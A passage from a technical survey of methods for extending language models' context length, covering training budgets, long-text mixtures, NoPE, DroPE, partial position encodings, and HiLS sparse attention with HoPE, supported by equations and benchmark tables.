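An experiment by Qiao and colleagues helps separate these skills from familiarity with new positions. They took versions of one 1.22-billion-parameter model that had trained for different amounts of time at 32,000 tokens. They then extended each to 128,000 tokens in the same way, with 2.1 billion tokens of training and a tenfold increase in RoPE's base. The versions with more training at 32,000 generally scored higher on RULER at 128,000, especially at finding needles. Some of this may reflect more training of any kind, but unfamiliar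 positions can't explain the difference, because all versions had equal practice with positions past 32,000.

### How much training is enough

*Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context* (Yao Fu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model mostly learns to use information anywhere in its input during ordinary pretraining, and that a little further training extends this ability to much longer texts. In the paper's experiments, 500 million to 5 billion tokens of further training were enough for a model to retrieve facts from anywhere in a 128,000-token input.

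Xiong and colleagues found some support for this view in 2023. Their ablations suggested that good performance did not depend mainly on having plenty of long text in the training data. Continued pretraining on long sequences also worked about as well as using them from the beginning, and took less computation. But their main Llama 2 models received 400 billion additional tokens, so the results are little help in judging whether 5 billion would be enough. Mehta and colleagues later provided better support when they found that a skill learned on texts of up to 8,000 tokens carried over to 128,000.

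The weak point of the argument is its reliance on needle retrieval, the easiest of the long-input skills. Qiao and colleagues followed harder ones for much longer. They trained 109 combinations of model size, short-text budget and long-text budget, and measured LongPPL. The best fit was a sum of a constant and three terms, each of which shrinks as the model or one of the budgets grows:

$$\ln(\text{LongPPL}) = c_0 + c_1 N^{-p} + c_2 S^{-q} + c_3 T^{-r}$$

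Here N is the number of parameters, S the number of tokens in the short stage and T the number in the long stage. The other letters are constants estimated from the data. According to the short-stage term, more training on 4,000-token sequences also improves predictions that need distant text, which partly supports Fu and colleagues. But a formula that added the two budgets together predicted the results of larger models less accurately, so long and short training are not interchangeable.

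Each additional billion tokens helps less than the one before, but the 1.22-billion-parameter model was still improving on RULER after training on about 100 billion tokens at a context length of 32,000. That is twenty times as many tokens as the upper end of Fu and colleagues' range. Most of the gain came from moderately difficult retrieval tasks. The improvement persisted after fine-tuning, both on long documents and on tasks that involve web searches and tools. The formula, fitted to smaller models, also accurately predicted this run's LongPPL, but it can't hold indefinitely because the estimated $c_0$ is negative and would eventually imply an impossible perplexity below 1.

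Both groups can be right about what they measured. A few billion tokens may be enough for a model to learn to find a single fact, while its ability to select among similar facts and combine them improves over a hundred billion or more. Qiao and colleagues cite other work in which task scores levelled off while finer measures of the model kept changing, so an early plateau on an easy test doesn't necessarily mean that further training has no effect.

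Some evidence supports stopping early at intermediate lengths. AliceAI's developers found that training on more than 50 billion tokens at a length of 32,000 brought no substantial improvement on long-input benchmarks, and they spent most of their extension budget at 256,000. Their model is much larger than Qiao and colleagues', uses ordinary full attention in only 12 of its 48 layers, and was meant to reach a length eight times greater. The Ai2 team, by contrast, found that a longer extension raised RULER scores, especially on the longest inputs, so it used 100 billion tokens instead of 50 billion to extend its larger model.

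### Mixing long and short text

Fu and colleagues consider the choice of text as important as its quantity. They raised the share of long documents while keeping the balance between domains the same. This worked better than adding books, which is the easiest way to get more long documents but changes the subject matter as well as the length.

Gao and colleagues nevertheless drew most of their long text from books and code repositories. They extended an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by training it on 20 billion tokens at a length of 64,000 and another 20 billion at 512,000, about a tenth as many tokens in total as Xiong and colleagues used. Roughly 60% of the text was long, and the rest was high-quality short text, which they found essential. They worked only with Llama 3 models of about this size, so they warn that their recipe may not suit other models.

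*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) calls 25% to 30% long text an "empirically validated sweet spot", but it bases this on what developers chose, not on tests of different proportions. Individual recipes vary far more. InternLM2 used about 9% long sequences and Qwen3 about 75%. In each stage of Qwen2.5-Turbo's training, 40% of sequences had the maximum length for that stage, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). K2-V2's developers required only that at least 30% of the text be short (*K2-V2*, 2025). Ai2 compared two mixtures and chose 34% long text over 66% because the higher share hurt performance on short tasks more.

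Part of this spread comes from different definitions of "long". A 10,000-token document counts as long for Olmo 3, which was first trained at a length of 8,192 tokens, but would be short in a 256,000-token stage. The supply of long documents also limits the choice. Only about 12,000 of the 22.3 million documents in Ai2's pool of long texts exceed a million tokens.

### Training past the target length

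Gao and colleagues also found that training at 512,000 tokens improved results at 64,000. This would be surprising if training only had to make positions familiar, since all distances below 64,000 had already occurred. But the greatest distances are rare in any sequence. In a text of 65,536 tokens, only the first and last tokens are 65,535 places apart. Such a text has about 234 pairs of tokens between 60,000 and 65,535 places apart for each training token. A single document of 524,288 tokens has about 4,900, or 21 times as many, so longer documents give much more practice at these distances.

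Later work is consistent with this but doesn't isolate it. In one of Bertsch and colleagues' tests, three models trained on 5 billion tokens at a length of 32,000 and 5 billion at 64,000 did worse than the same models trained on all 10 billion at 64,000. Bertsch and colleagues think the likely cause is the smaller number of tokens at the full length. But the two recipes also rescaled RoPE differently, so the lengths may not explain the whole gap.

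In Qiao and colleagues' experiment, training at 32,000 tokens also improved results at 128,000. A developer with a fixed budget could therefore reasonably train on more tokens at a moderate length, where each token takes less computation, or on fewer at a greater length. Nobody seems to have compared these options for a large model while holding computation constant.

### Llama 4 Scout: trained at 256,000 tokens, advertised at 10 million

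Meta released Llama 4 Scout in 2025 with an advertised limit of 10 million tokens. Both its pretraining and its later training used sequences of 256,000 tokens, according to *Llama 4 Scout*, a guide by the software vendor Verdent. The model therefore relies on its design to handle inputs up to about 39 times longer than those it was trained on. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of public information, calls this design iRoPE. According to R&D World, some attention layers have no position encoding, and the model rescales its attention scores when it reads long inputs. Layers without position encoding avoid rotation angles that didn't appear in training. The rescaling is meant to keep attention from spreading too thinly, but neither feature trains the model to choose among 10 million tokens.

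The long-input benchmark in Meta's *Llama 4* results is MTOB, where the model translates between English and Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, using a grammar book in its input. Google's Gemma report puts half of the book at about 128,000 tokens and the whole at about 256,000. Scores measure the overlap in character sequences with a correct translation, out of 100:

| | Into Kalamang, half book | Into Kalamang, full book | Into English, half book | Into English, full book |
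|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 42.2 | 39.7 | 36.6 | 36.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.0 | 50.8 | 46.4 | 46.7 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 52.9 | 54.3 | 48.6 | 46.2 |

The full book is only about as long as Scout's training length, so these scores can't support a claim about inputs 39 times as long. Even within that length, the second half of the book did not help Scout. It didn't consistently help the other two models either, so the material may be part of the reason.

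There is little evidence from outside Meta on how well Scout handles long inputs. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions early users on Reddit who found that Scout's performance began to decline at 32,000 tokens. These reports are second-hand and informal, and they don't identify which tasks failed. According to the same item, Meta says that processing 1.4 million tokens, about a seventh of the advertised limit, requires eight Nvidia H100 processors. The advertised 10 million tokens is the input length the software accepts. For work that depends on finding and combining facts, I would not rely on Scout past 256,000 tokens without first testing it on that work.

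## Removing position encodings: NoPE and DroPE

Llama 4 Scout has no position encoding in some of its layers, and NoPE models have none in any layer. NoPE models therefore have no rotation angles or distance penalties that could take unfamiliar values past the training length L, but they predict language less well than RoPE models trained on the same amount of text. Gelberg and colleagues try to combine the advantages of both in DroPE by training a model with RoPE, deleting RoPE, and briefly continuing training at the original length. The resulting models can find planted facts in texts several times longer than L, but their lead on ordinary long documents is much smaller. Even the brief further training takes billions of tokens.

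### How order follows from the causal mask

The causal mask lets each token see one more token than the one before it could, and a model can learn to count how many it sees. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that a single layer is enough. Suppose every text opens with the same special marker, and one head gives equal scores to all the tokens it can see. If the marker has the value 1 and all other tokens have the value 0, the head's output at place t is

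$$o_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} v_j = \frac{1}{t}$$

The output is 0.25 at the fourth place and 0.2 at the fifth, and the rest of the layer can turn these fractions back into 4 and 5. Later layers can then compute distances. If a query at place n contains the entries 1 and −n, and a key at place m contains m and 1, their dot product adds m − n to the score, which is ALiBi's penalty with a slope of 1.

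The proof shows only that suitable weights exist. To find out what training produces, Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the attention patterns of different models on the same inputs. NoPE's patterns were most like those of the T5 bias and least like those of RoPE and the sinusoidal encoding.

This way of counting gets less precise as the text grows. Neighbouring values of 1/t differ by only about one part in t, so in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, they round to the same number after a few hundred tokens. A model may have other signals to use, but it would be surprising if NoPE could count exactly to 10,000. Past L, the fraction is also smaller than any that occurred in training, so the model can still meet unfamiliar inputs even with the mask.

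### Ten synthetic tasks

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained 107-million-parameter models from scratch, each on one of ten tasks. The tasks included copying and reversing lists of words, adding numbers, sorting, and turning commands such as "jump twice and run left" into a series of actions. For the eight tasks whose examples they generated themselves, they trained on examples of length up to 20 and tested on examples of length up to 40. An answer counted only if it was completely correct.

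At the trained lengths, nearly all models were close to perfect. On longer examples, NoPE had the best average rank, though the T5 bias did about as well on many tasks. ALiBi ranked in the middle, and RoPE and the sinusoidal encoding did poorly. But a method can rank best even when every method fails. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points out that on one version of the copying task, neither NoPE nor the sinusoidal encoding worked at twice the trained length.

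The same paper attributes part of NoPE's advantage to the design of the test. The models with absolute encodings were trained on only the first positions, so the vectors for later positions had not occurred in training. In the paper's own experiments, all position vectors occurred in training, and absolute encodings generalised better than NoPE. This fits the paper's theory, in which the fraction 1/t is a weaker signal than an explicit position.

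The result may also not apply to language for other reasons. Attention can't spread very thin over 40 items, but dilution becomes a serious problem in a text of thousands of tokens. Kazemnejad and colleagues also trained three models with about a billion parameters on computer code, with L = 1,024. Past that length, RoPE's perplexity rose sharply. NoPE and ALiBi both remained stable up to almost twice L, and beyond that ALiBi was the more stable of the two. When they fine-tuned these models on the original ten tasks, the choice of encoding no longer made any difference, because the examples were all much shorter than 1,024 tokens.

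*Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) describes a NoPE model with 1.1 billion parameters, trained on about 100 billion tokens with L = 2,048. Past L, its perplexity rose, but less than a RoPE model's. NoPE's perplexity also rose in Li and colleagues' tests of FIRE, where it was 35% higher at 8,192 tokens than at 2,048.

### Longer distances in a text of fixed length

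Most tests of extrapolation both lengthen the input and move the relevant tokens further apart. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, separate the two changes by keeping every sequence at 256 tokens. Their models had to copy ten tokens after a delay, which was between 15 and 25 tokens in training and up to 120 in testing.

NoPE generalised best to new delays and RoPE worst. The sequences were no longer than in training, so unfamiliar rotation angles can't explain RoPE's failure here. RoPE may make it easy to learn the particular distances in the training data, which doesn't help at other distances.

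The advantage depended on model size. Small models with NoPE struggled to learn the copying task even at the trained delays, while those with RoPE and ALiBi were much more reliable. Nevermann and Gros report the best of five runs for each encoding and have not yet tested pretrained language models.

### Why NoPE learns more slowly

Leaving out the position encoding from the start may help a model extrapolate, but Gelberg and colleagues found that it also raises perplexity. They trained models with 494 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text in sequences of 1,024 tokens. The RoPE model reached a perplexity of 21.72 and the NoPE model 23.77, where lower is better.

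Their explanation begins with an extreme case, a text that consists of one token repeated over and over. Every place then has the same query q, key k and value v, so for a NoPE head

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}} = c, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{c}}{i\,e^{c}} = \frac{1}{i}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \frac{v}{i} = v$$

The output is the same at every place, so the next layer also receives identical vectors, and so on to the top of the model. The attention weights are 1/i whatever the query and key matrices contain. A small change to those matrices therefore has no effect on the loss $\mathcal{L}$, and the gradients that training would use to improve them vanish:

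$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_Q} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_K} = 0$$

With RoPE, the attention score still varies with the distance between the two positions, because the rotation depends on that distance. A RoPE head can therefore favour some distances even in this text, and training can strengthen the preference.

Real texts contain different tokens, so Gelberg and colleagues extend the argument with a measure of how far a head prefers certain positions. For a text of T tokens it is

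$$A^c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j \le i} c_{ij}\,a_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{j \le i} c_{ij} = 0$$

The numbers $c_{ij}$ describe the attention pattern of interest. For a head that attends to the previous token, $c_{ij}$ is positive for that token and negative for the others. Gelberg and colleagues prove that if the vectors entering a NoPE model's first layer differ by at most a small ε, then in every layer both $A^c$ and its gradients are at most a constant times ε. They add that training starts from small random token vectors, which are close together.

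That last step is doubtful because these models scale every vector to a standard length before each attention layer, and after scaling, independent random vectors are far apart. The gradients that Gelberg and colleagues measured at the start of training are better evidence. For heads that attend to the current or previous token, the gradients were far smaller in NoPE than in RoPE, and the gap grew in deeper layers.

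Removing RoPE later in training gave better results, which also supports their account. The final perplexity was 22.42 when they removed it halfway through, but 21.73 when they removed it after 14 of the 16 billion tokens, which is practically the same as with RoPE throughout. Position encodings therefore seem to matter most while the model is still forming its attention patterns.

### DroPE at twice the training length

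The version that loses RoPE after 14 billion tokens is the DroPE model. Its last 2 billion tokens also come in sequences of 1,024, so it sees no longer texts and takes no more training than the models it competes with. When it reads a longer text, Gelberg and colleagues multiply its attention scores by

$$\beta = 1 + 0.412 \ln S$$

where S is the length of the text divided by L. Like YaRN's multiplier, this counteracts attention dilution. They chose the constant by minimising perplexity on held-out texts of the target length, so the method does use some long text, though not to train the weights.

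They tested retrieval at 2,048 tokens with four needles in each text. The model had to give the numbers for several listed keys, the number for one key, or all the numbers that belong to a single key. RNoPE-SWA is a hybrid that has RoPE in only some layers. Success rates over 500 trials, in per cent, were:

| | Several keys | One key of four | All values of one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |
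| NoPE | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| RNoPE-SWA | 5.2 | 25.6 | 20.6 |
| RoPE, NTK-aware | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| RoPE, YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| ALiBi | 5.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Plain RoPE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

DroPE scores highest on all three tasks, but its two-point lead over NoPE on the last one could be due to chance. The scores are also low, given that a model that read only the second half of the text, but read it perfectly, would get about 50% on the one-key task. These models are small and may not read even 1,024 tokens perfectly, so we can't tell from the table alone how much DroPE gains from the extra text.

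### SmolLM and Llama 2

The evidence is stronger for SmolLM, the 360-million-parameter model with L = 2,048 on which YaRN did no better than cropping. Its developers had trained it on 600 billion tokens. Gelberg and colleagues deleted RoPE and continued training at 2,048 tokens, with budgets of 30, 60 and 120 billion tokens. They also normalised the queries and keys, which prevented instability at the high learning rate they used. The figures are percentages of single needles found, and LongRoPE2 is another method of rescaling RoPE:

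| | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroPE | 74.9 | 55.0 | 52.2 |
| YaRN | 48.3 | 25.6 | 12.2 |
| LongRoPE2 | 44.2 | 26.2 | 16.5 |
| Last 2,048 tokens as share of input | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |

At eight times the training length, DroPE finds four times as many needles as a model that retrieved perfectly from only the last 2,048 tokens would, so it must be retrieving some from more distant text. The comparison with YaRN is less fair, because the DroPE model had at least 30 billion tokens of extra training while the YaRN model had none. A different base model could also change the ranking, since Hu and colleagues' model found 74% of needles at eight times its training length with YaRN alone.

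On real documents, the size of DroPE's lead over YaRN depends on the choice of tasks. On the four LongBench tasks in the paper's main results, DroPE averages 19.4 and YaRN 12.9. On the whole of LongBench, reported in the appendix, DroPE averages 13.8 and YaRN 13.1. If the appendix weights all tasks equally, DroPE must have averaged slightly below YaRN on the other tasks.

DroPE did better on long inputs in one breakdown of scores by length. On questions about documents from several fields, it scored 30.1 for inputs of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, compared with 21.6 for NTK-aware scaling and 20.1 for YaRN. On inputs below 4,000 tokens, it scored slightly lower than both.

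Gelberg and colleagues also converted two larger models, using 20 billion tokens for each. The table shows averages over three LongBench tasks:

| | Unmodified | NTK-aware | YaRN | DroPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM, 1.7 billion parameters | 3.1 | 18.5 | 16.2 | 21.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20.0 | 21.9 | 19.1 | 26.1 |

The Llama comparison leaves out an important baseline, the original model with its input cropped to 4,096 tokens. In Lu and colleagues' study, cropping scored seven points higher on LongBench than NTK-aware scaling applied without further training. That gap is larger than DroPE's lead in the Llama comparison.

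### Whether DroPE replaces training on long texts

Gelberg and colleagues present DroPE as a way to extend a model's context without computationally heavy fine-tuning on long sequences. The claim is fair for a model still in training, since DroPE used the last 2 billion of 16 billion tokens already planned, but it is much weaker for a finished model. Lu and colleagues extended Llama-2-7B to 32,768 tokens with a billion tokens of longer text. DroPE used 20 billion tokens of short text on the same model, which took about 13 times as much computation by a standard estimate (six operations per parameter and token, plus attention). Fewer tokens might have been enough for DroPE, but even 5 billion would take about three times as much computation as Lu and colleagues used.

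There is also no evidence that the DroPE version reads long texts better than Lu and colleagues' trained models, because Gelberg and colleagues report no RULER results for Llama 2. DroPE's clear advantage is that it doesn't need long training documents or hardware that can train on long sequences.

The Allen Institute for AI has since used the method in a released model, but in addition to long training. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, describe a 7-billion-parameter model in which only a quarter of the layers use attention. The others are Gated DeltaNet layers, which read the text token by token and keep a running summary of fixed size. After the main training, the team deleted RoPE and trained on 100 billion tokens from a mixture rich in long documents. A second version went through the same stage with YaRN. Their RULER scores, in per cent, were:

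| | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaRN | 92.8 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| DroPE | 92.2 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

YaRN is slightly ahead up to 16,000 tokens, and DroPE is eight points ahead at 64,000. This is good independent evidence that removing RoPE helps at long range, even when the model trains on long texts. The result may not apply to an ordinary Transformer, though. Merrill and colleagues suspect that DroPE suits their design because the recurrent layers already track token order. They don't report how the model performs without training on the long documents.

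### Position encodings in only some layers

A third option is to keep RoPE in most layers and leave it out of the rest. SWAN-GPT, RNoPE and Llama 4's iRoPE work this way. On long inputs, the RoPE layers attend only to a recent window, so the distances between tokens stay within the range used in training, while the NoPE layers attend to the whole text. Some models combine NoPE attention with recurrent layers instead. Granite-4.0-H 1B, one such model examined in *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), has nine recurrent layers for every attention layer.

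In *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, Liu, He and Qiu (2026) trained such hybrids with 376 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, with L = 4,000. On longer texts, they limited the RoPE layers to the latest 4,000 tokens and scaled up the attention scores in the NoPE layers with the logarithm of the length. This worked far better than NTK-aware scaling and required no further training.

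Three parts RoPE to one part NoPE worked best in most cases, so a larger share of NoPE did not necessarily improve extrapolation. To find out why, Liu and colleagues checked how often the needle was among the 64 tokens to which a head attended most. NoPE heads included it more often than RoPE heads, but they were less selective and picked up more irrelevant text. Adding random noise to the RoPE heads lowered RULER scores more than adding it to the NoPE heads, even though the NoPE heads were better at locating the needle. The model evidently needs many selective heads to filter what a few broadly searching heads find.

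Other comparisons of hybrids have produced conflicting results. In *Online Vector Quantized Attention* (2026), a model that alternates windowed RoPE layers with NoPE layers was consistently the strongest baseline. In Gelberg and colleagues' tests, RNoPE-SWA did worse than plain NoPE on all three retrieval tasks.

Liu and colleagues also compared extrapolation with continued pretraining on 5 billion tokens, in sequences of 32,000. The hybrid that extrapolated best combined NoPE layers with RoPE layers that had a window of only 128 tokens. After continued pretraining, it did worse than hybrids with recurrent layers, and in some cases no better than it had by extrapolation alone. The training had mostly changed the windowed layers. This improved predictions from nearby text, but those layers could not reach distant text, which limited what the model gained from long documents. Widening the window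 to 2,048 tokens during this stage helped, as did a training loss that gives more weight to tokens that depend on distant text.

A released hybrid shows that the design doesn't guarantee extrapolation. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters and mixes RoPE and NoPE layers, found every single needle at its training length of 4,000 tokens and none at 8,000. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, limited its RoPE layers to a 4,000-token window, which made almost no difference. They then trained it on another billion tokens, still at 4,000, with dropout, a standard technique that randomly sets some numbers inside the network to zero during training. VPAD is their own version, which keeps the average and spread of those numbers closer to what the model encounters in use. Scores in per cent were:

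| | One needle, 8,000 | One needle, 256,000 | RULER, 4,000 | RULER, 8,000 | RULER, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window only | 0 | 0 | 83.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Further training, no dropout | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Further training, dropout | 100 | 100 | 74.1 | 50.6 | 25.5 |
| Further training, VPAD | 100 | 99.2 | 77.8 | 54.3 | 27.4 |

The last three rows have the same position encoding and number of extra tokens, so dropout must have made the difference. Vasylenko and colleagues conclude that a model can overfit to its training length, much as it can overfit to particular examples. As they trained a smaller model from scratch, its extrapolation improved at first and then got worse. This may explain why Liu and colleagues' hybrids, trained on only 50 billion tokens, extrapolated while SmolLM3 did not.

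Performance on the harder RULER tasks still fell with length. The VPAD model's RULER score dropped by almost a third when the length first doubled and by nearly two thirds by 32,000 tokens, although the model found single needles almost perfectly at 256,000 tokens.

Vasylenko and colleagues also compared their approach with SmolLM3's official base model. Both versions started from the same checkpoint. The official model was trained on a further 100 billion tokens, with a final training length of 64,000. Their version was trained on 1.5 billion tokens at a length of 8,000, with VPAD and attention scores that grow with the length of the text. The task was to learn a classification from many examples in the input. Their version scored higher at 8,000 tokens (62.5 to 54.5), but the official model scored higher at 64,000 (78.2 to 72.8) and, with YaRN, at 128,000 (83.3 to 74.1). At 512,000 tokens,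 eight times the official model's training length, their version was ahead again (76.2 to 57.4).

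## Extrapolation from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens with sparse attention

A small model trained only on 8,192-token sequences has found planted facts in texts 64 times as long. Its position encoding, HoPE, produces no rotation angles that were absent from training. HoPE alone can't explain the result, because an ordinary Transformer with HoPE finds nothing at 131,072 tokens. The successful model also uses sparse attention, in which each token attends to only a small selection of the text. This is probably the best counterexample so far to the view that models need training on long texts, but the evidence comes mostly from synthetic tasks that the model was trained on.

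### Attention dilution and log-length scaling

Even a perfect position encoding would not prevent attention dilution. If one relevant token scores 10 points above all the others, which score the same, it receives $e^{10}/(e^{10}+n-1)$ of the attention in a text of n tokens. Its share is 73% at 8,192 tokens, 14% at 131,072 and 4% at 524,288.

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, proposed multiplying the attention scores by the logarithm of the length. To leave a trained model unchanged at its training length L, one can use the factor ln n / ln L instead. A lead of m points then gives a share of

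$$\frac{n^{\,m/\ln L}}{n^{\,m/\ln L} + n - 1}$$

With L = 8,192, a lead of 10 now gets 78% of the attention at 131,072 tokens and 81% at 524,288. For leads below ln L, which is about 9, the share still shrinks as the context grows, but slowly. A lead of 8 gets 27% at 8,192 tokens and 19% at 524,288, where it would otherwise get 0.6%.

Chiang and Cholak tested scaling on machine translation. It made no significant difference when training and test sentences had similar lengths, but it helped significantly when the model trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and translated longer ones. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) reports a similar result for HypeNet, a model that combines ordinary attention with a kind that needs less compute. Without scaling, HypeNet's needle retrieval worked only slightly past the training length. A constant scaling factor of 1.5 helped, and a factor that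 grew with position helped most.

The logarithm has some theoretical support. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified model in which a smaller factor makes all token vectors collapse towards one direction, while a larger one makes each token attend only to itself. In *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, Hayase and Karakida (2026) show that the right factor depends on how many competitors score close to the top, and can grow as slowly as the square root of the logarithm or as fast as the logarithm squared. The example above, in which every competitor has the same score, is only one case.

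Sparse attention limits the number of competing tokens instead. If a head attends to 2,560 tokens however long the text is, a token whose attention score is 10 higher than the others' always receives 90% of the attention. The difficulty is making sure the relevant token is among the 2,560.

### How HiLS selects text

Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right*, designed HiLS to make this selection. It divides the text into chunks of 64 tokens. Each query attends to a local window of about 512 tokens and to the 32 earlier chunks that score highest, which adds another 2,048. Ideally, it would choose the chunks that would receive the most weight under full attention:

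$$Z_c = \sum_{j \in c} e^{s_j}$$

Computing this sum exactly requires scoring every token, which is the work sparse attention is meant to avoid. Many sparse methods therefore average the keys in a chunk and score the average, which gives the mean of the token scores. This works badly when only one token in a chunk is relevant. For example, one chunk might have a single token that scores 10 and 63 that score 0, while another has 64 tokens that each score 1. The first chunk has 127 times as much attention weight as the second, but its mean score is only 0.16, so a selector based on averages ranks the second higher.

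HiLS ends each chunk with an extra landmark token. The landmark attends to the tokens of its chunk with weights $p_j$, and these weights produce a summary key and a correction:

$$\hat{s}_c = \frac{q \cdot k_c'}{\sqrt{d}} + b_c', \qquad k_c' = \sum_{j \in c} p_j k_j, \qquad b_c' = -\sum_{j \in c} p_j \ln p_j$$

If the landmark puts all its weight on the needle in the first chunk, the chunk's score is 10, almost exactly the logarithm of its true weight. With equal weights in the second chunk, the score is 1 + ln 64 ≈ 5.2, which is also correct. But the landmark comes before the question, so the model must learn which tokens are likely to matter for later questions.

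Training can teach it this because the chunk scores also determine how much weight each selected chunk receives in the output. If a useless chunk scores highly, the model's predictions get worse, and training lowers the score. Other sparse methods discard the scores once they have chosen the chunks, so the prediction loss can't correct them directly. In an ablation at 524,288 tokens, replacing the summary keys with averages reduced single-needle accuracy from 99% to 24%. Removing a small learned adjustment to the query reduced it to 39%, a drop that Hu, Wei and colleagues can't yet fully explain.

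### HoPE: keeping only the fast rotations

HoPE (Chen, Lv and colleagues, 2024) starts from RoPE and stops the rotation of the slow pairs. The paper found that pairs that complete between half a turn and a full turn within the training length most strongly influenced how attention varied with position. Beyond that length, these pairs enter a part of the cycle that training never covered. Even slower pairs behaved almost as if they carried no position signal, so HoPE stops both groups. The fast pairs still mark the order of nearby tokens, and the stopped pairs can match content at any distance. Google's p-RoPE in Gemma 4 follows a similar principle.

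In full-attention models with 125 million parameters and L = 512, HoPE helped, but perplexity still rose from 8.5 at 512 tokens to 13.0 at 4,096. In a copying test well past the training length, HoPE got 31% right, compared with 22% for KERPLE, 1% for ALiBi and 0% for RoPE.

Hu, Wei and colleagues suspect that HoPE also suits HiLS because its non-rotating pairs preserve the content of summary keys. A summary key is a weighted sum of keys from different positions. RoPE rotates each of these keys by a different amount, which may blur the content of the sum.

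### Four encodings and four architectures

Xinying Hu and colleagues also made two controlled comparisons in the study described above, where they tested YaRN on an ordinary RoPE model. One varied the encoding while keeping HiLS fixed, and the other varied the architecture while keeping HoPE fixed. All models have 345 million parameters and trained on about 30 billion tokens in 8,192-token sequences. In these models, HoPE keeps 23 of the 32 pairs in each head rotating.

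The comparison includes two other sparse methods. Native Sparse Attention (NSA) ranks blocks by compressed summaries and selects a fixed number. DashAttention can select more blocks as the text grows. The models had to find a single needle, find two needles among several, and track variables. Average scores over the three tasks, in per cent, were:

| | 8,192 | 16,384 | 32,768 | 131,072 | 524,288 |
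|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiLS, HoPE | 88 | 83 | 85 | 86 | 81 |
| HiLS, T5 bias | 92 | 88 | 82 | 65 | 63 |
| HiLS, NoPE | 89 | 67 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| HiLS, RoPE | 73 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full attention, HoPE | 84 | 69 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| NSA, HoPE | 60 | 29 | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| DashAttention, HoPE | 57 | 34 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

At 524,288 tokens, HiLS with HoPE still scored 99% on single needles, 91% on two needles and 52% on variable tracking. With the T5 bias, scores fell mostly on the two harder tasks, to 66% on two needles and 27% on variable tracking.

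Neither HiLS nor HoPE is enough alone. HiLS with RoPE fails at the first length beyond training. Dynamic YaRN brings its single-needle accuracy back to 71% at 131,072 tokens, so unfamiliar rotation angles must cause much of that failure. But HiLS with NoPE also fails, even though it has no rotation angles. Xinying Hu and colleagues used three diagnostics to find out why the models differ.

### Positional overfitting in NoPE

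A model with no position encoding (NoPE) can learn to count tokens through the causal mask. To measure how much position information the models carried, the researchers trained a small separate network, called a probe, on each layer's vectors to predict a token's position within the first 8,192. They compared its average error with that of always guessing the same position. The probes reduced this error by 47% for HiLS with NoPE, 37% with the T5 bias and 15% with HoPE, so absolute position was easiest to recover from the NoPE model.

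This record became clearer as training went on. Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, the NoPE model's average score on the three tasks rose from 82% to 89% at 8,192 tokens but fell from 42% to 1% at 131,072. Xinying Hu and colleagues call this positional overfitting, meaning that the model learns to rely on position patterns that hold only within the training length. In the middle layers, probes fitted on the first 8,192 tokens stayed fairly accurate up to about 16,000 tokens, then got worse over much the same range as the model's retrieval did.

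The T5 version complicates this account because its probes lost accuracy over a similar range, yet the model still found 96% of single needles at 524,288 tokens. A probe shows that position can be read from the vectors, but not that the model relies on it for retrieval. Removing the position information from a trained NoPE model would be a better test.

### Entropy drift in full attention

The second diagnostic measures how widely attention spreads. For attention weights $a_t$, the entropy is

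$$H = -\sum_t a_t \ln a_t$$

Attention spread equally over k tokens has an entropy H of ln k, so $e^H$ is roughly the number of tokens that share the attention. In the full-attention model with HoPE, entropy rose from 4.44 at 8,192 tokens to 7.07 at 65,536, so the number of tokens sharing the attention rose from about 85 to about 1,180. The queries and the last 8,192 tokens were the same at both lengths, so only the added earlier text can have caused the change.

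Between the same two lengths, the average change in entropy was 2.64 for full attention and 1.38 for DashAttention, but only 0.31 for NSA and 0.20 for HiLS with HoPE. A fixed selection budget evidently helps keep entropy stable but doesn't guarantee it, since the change for HiLS was 1.45 with NoPE and 1.73 with RoPE.

Xinying Hu and colleagues then added log-length scaling to the full-attention model without changing its weights. They multiplied the query at position n by

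$$\alpha = 1 + 0.1 \ln\frac{n}{8192}$$

for positions past 8,192. For a token with a lead of 10, this multiplies $e^{10}$ by exactly n/8,192, so its share of the attention stays at 73% at any length. The change halved the entropy drift and had a large effect on retrieval:

| | 32,768 | 65,536 | 131,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
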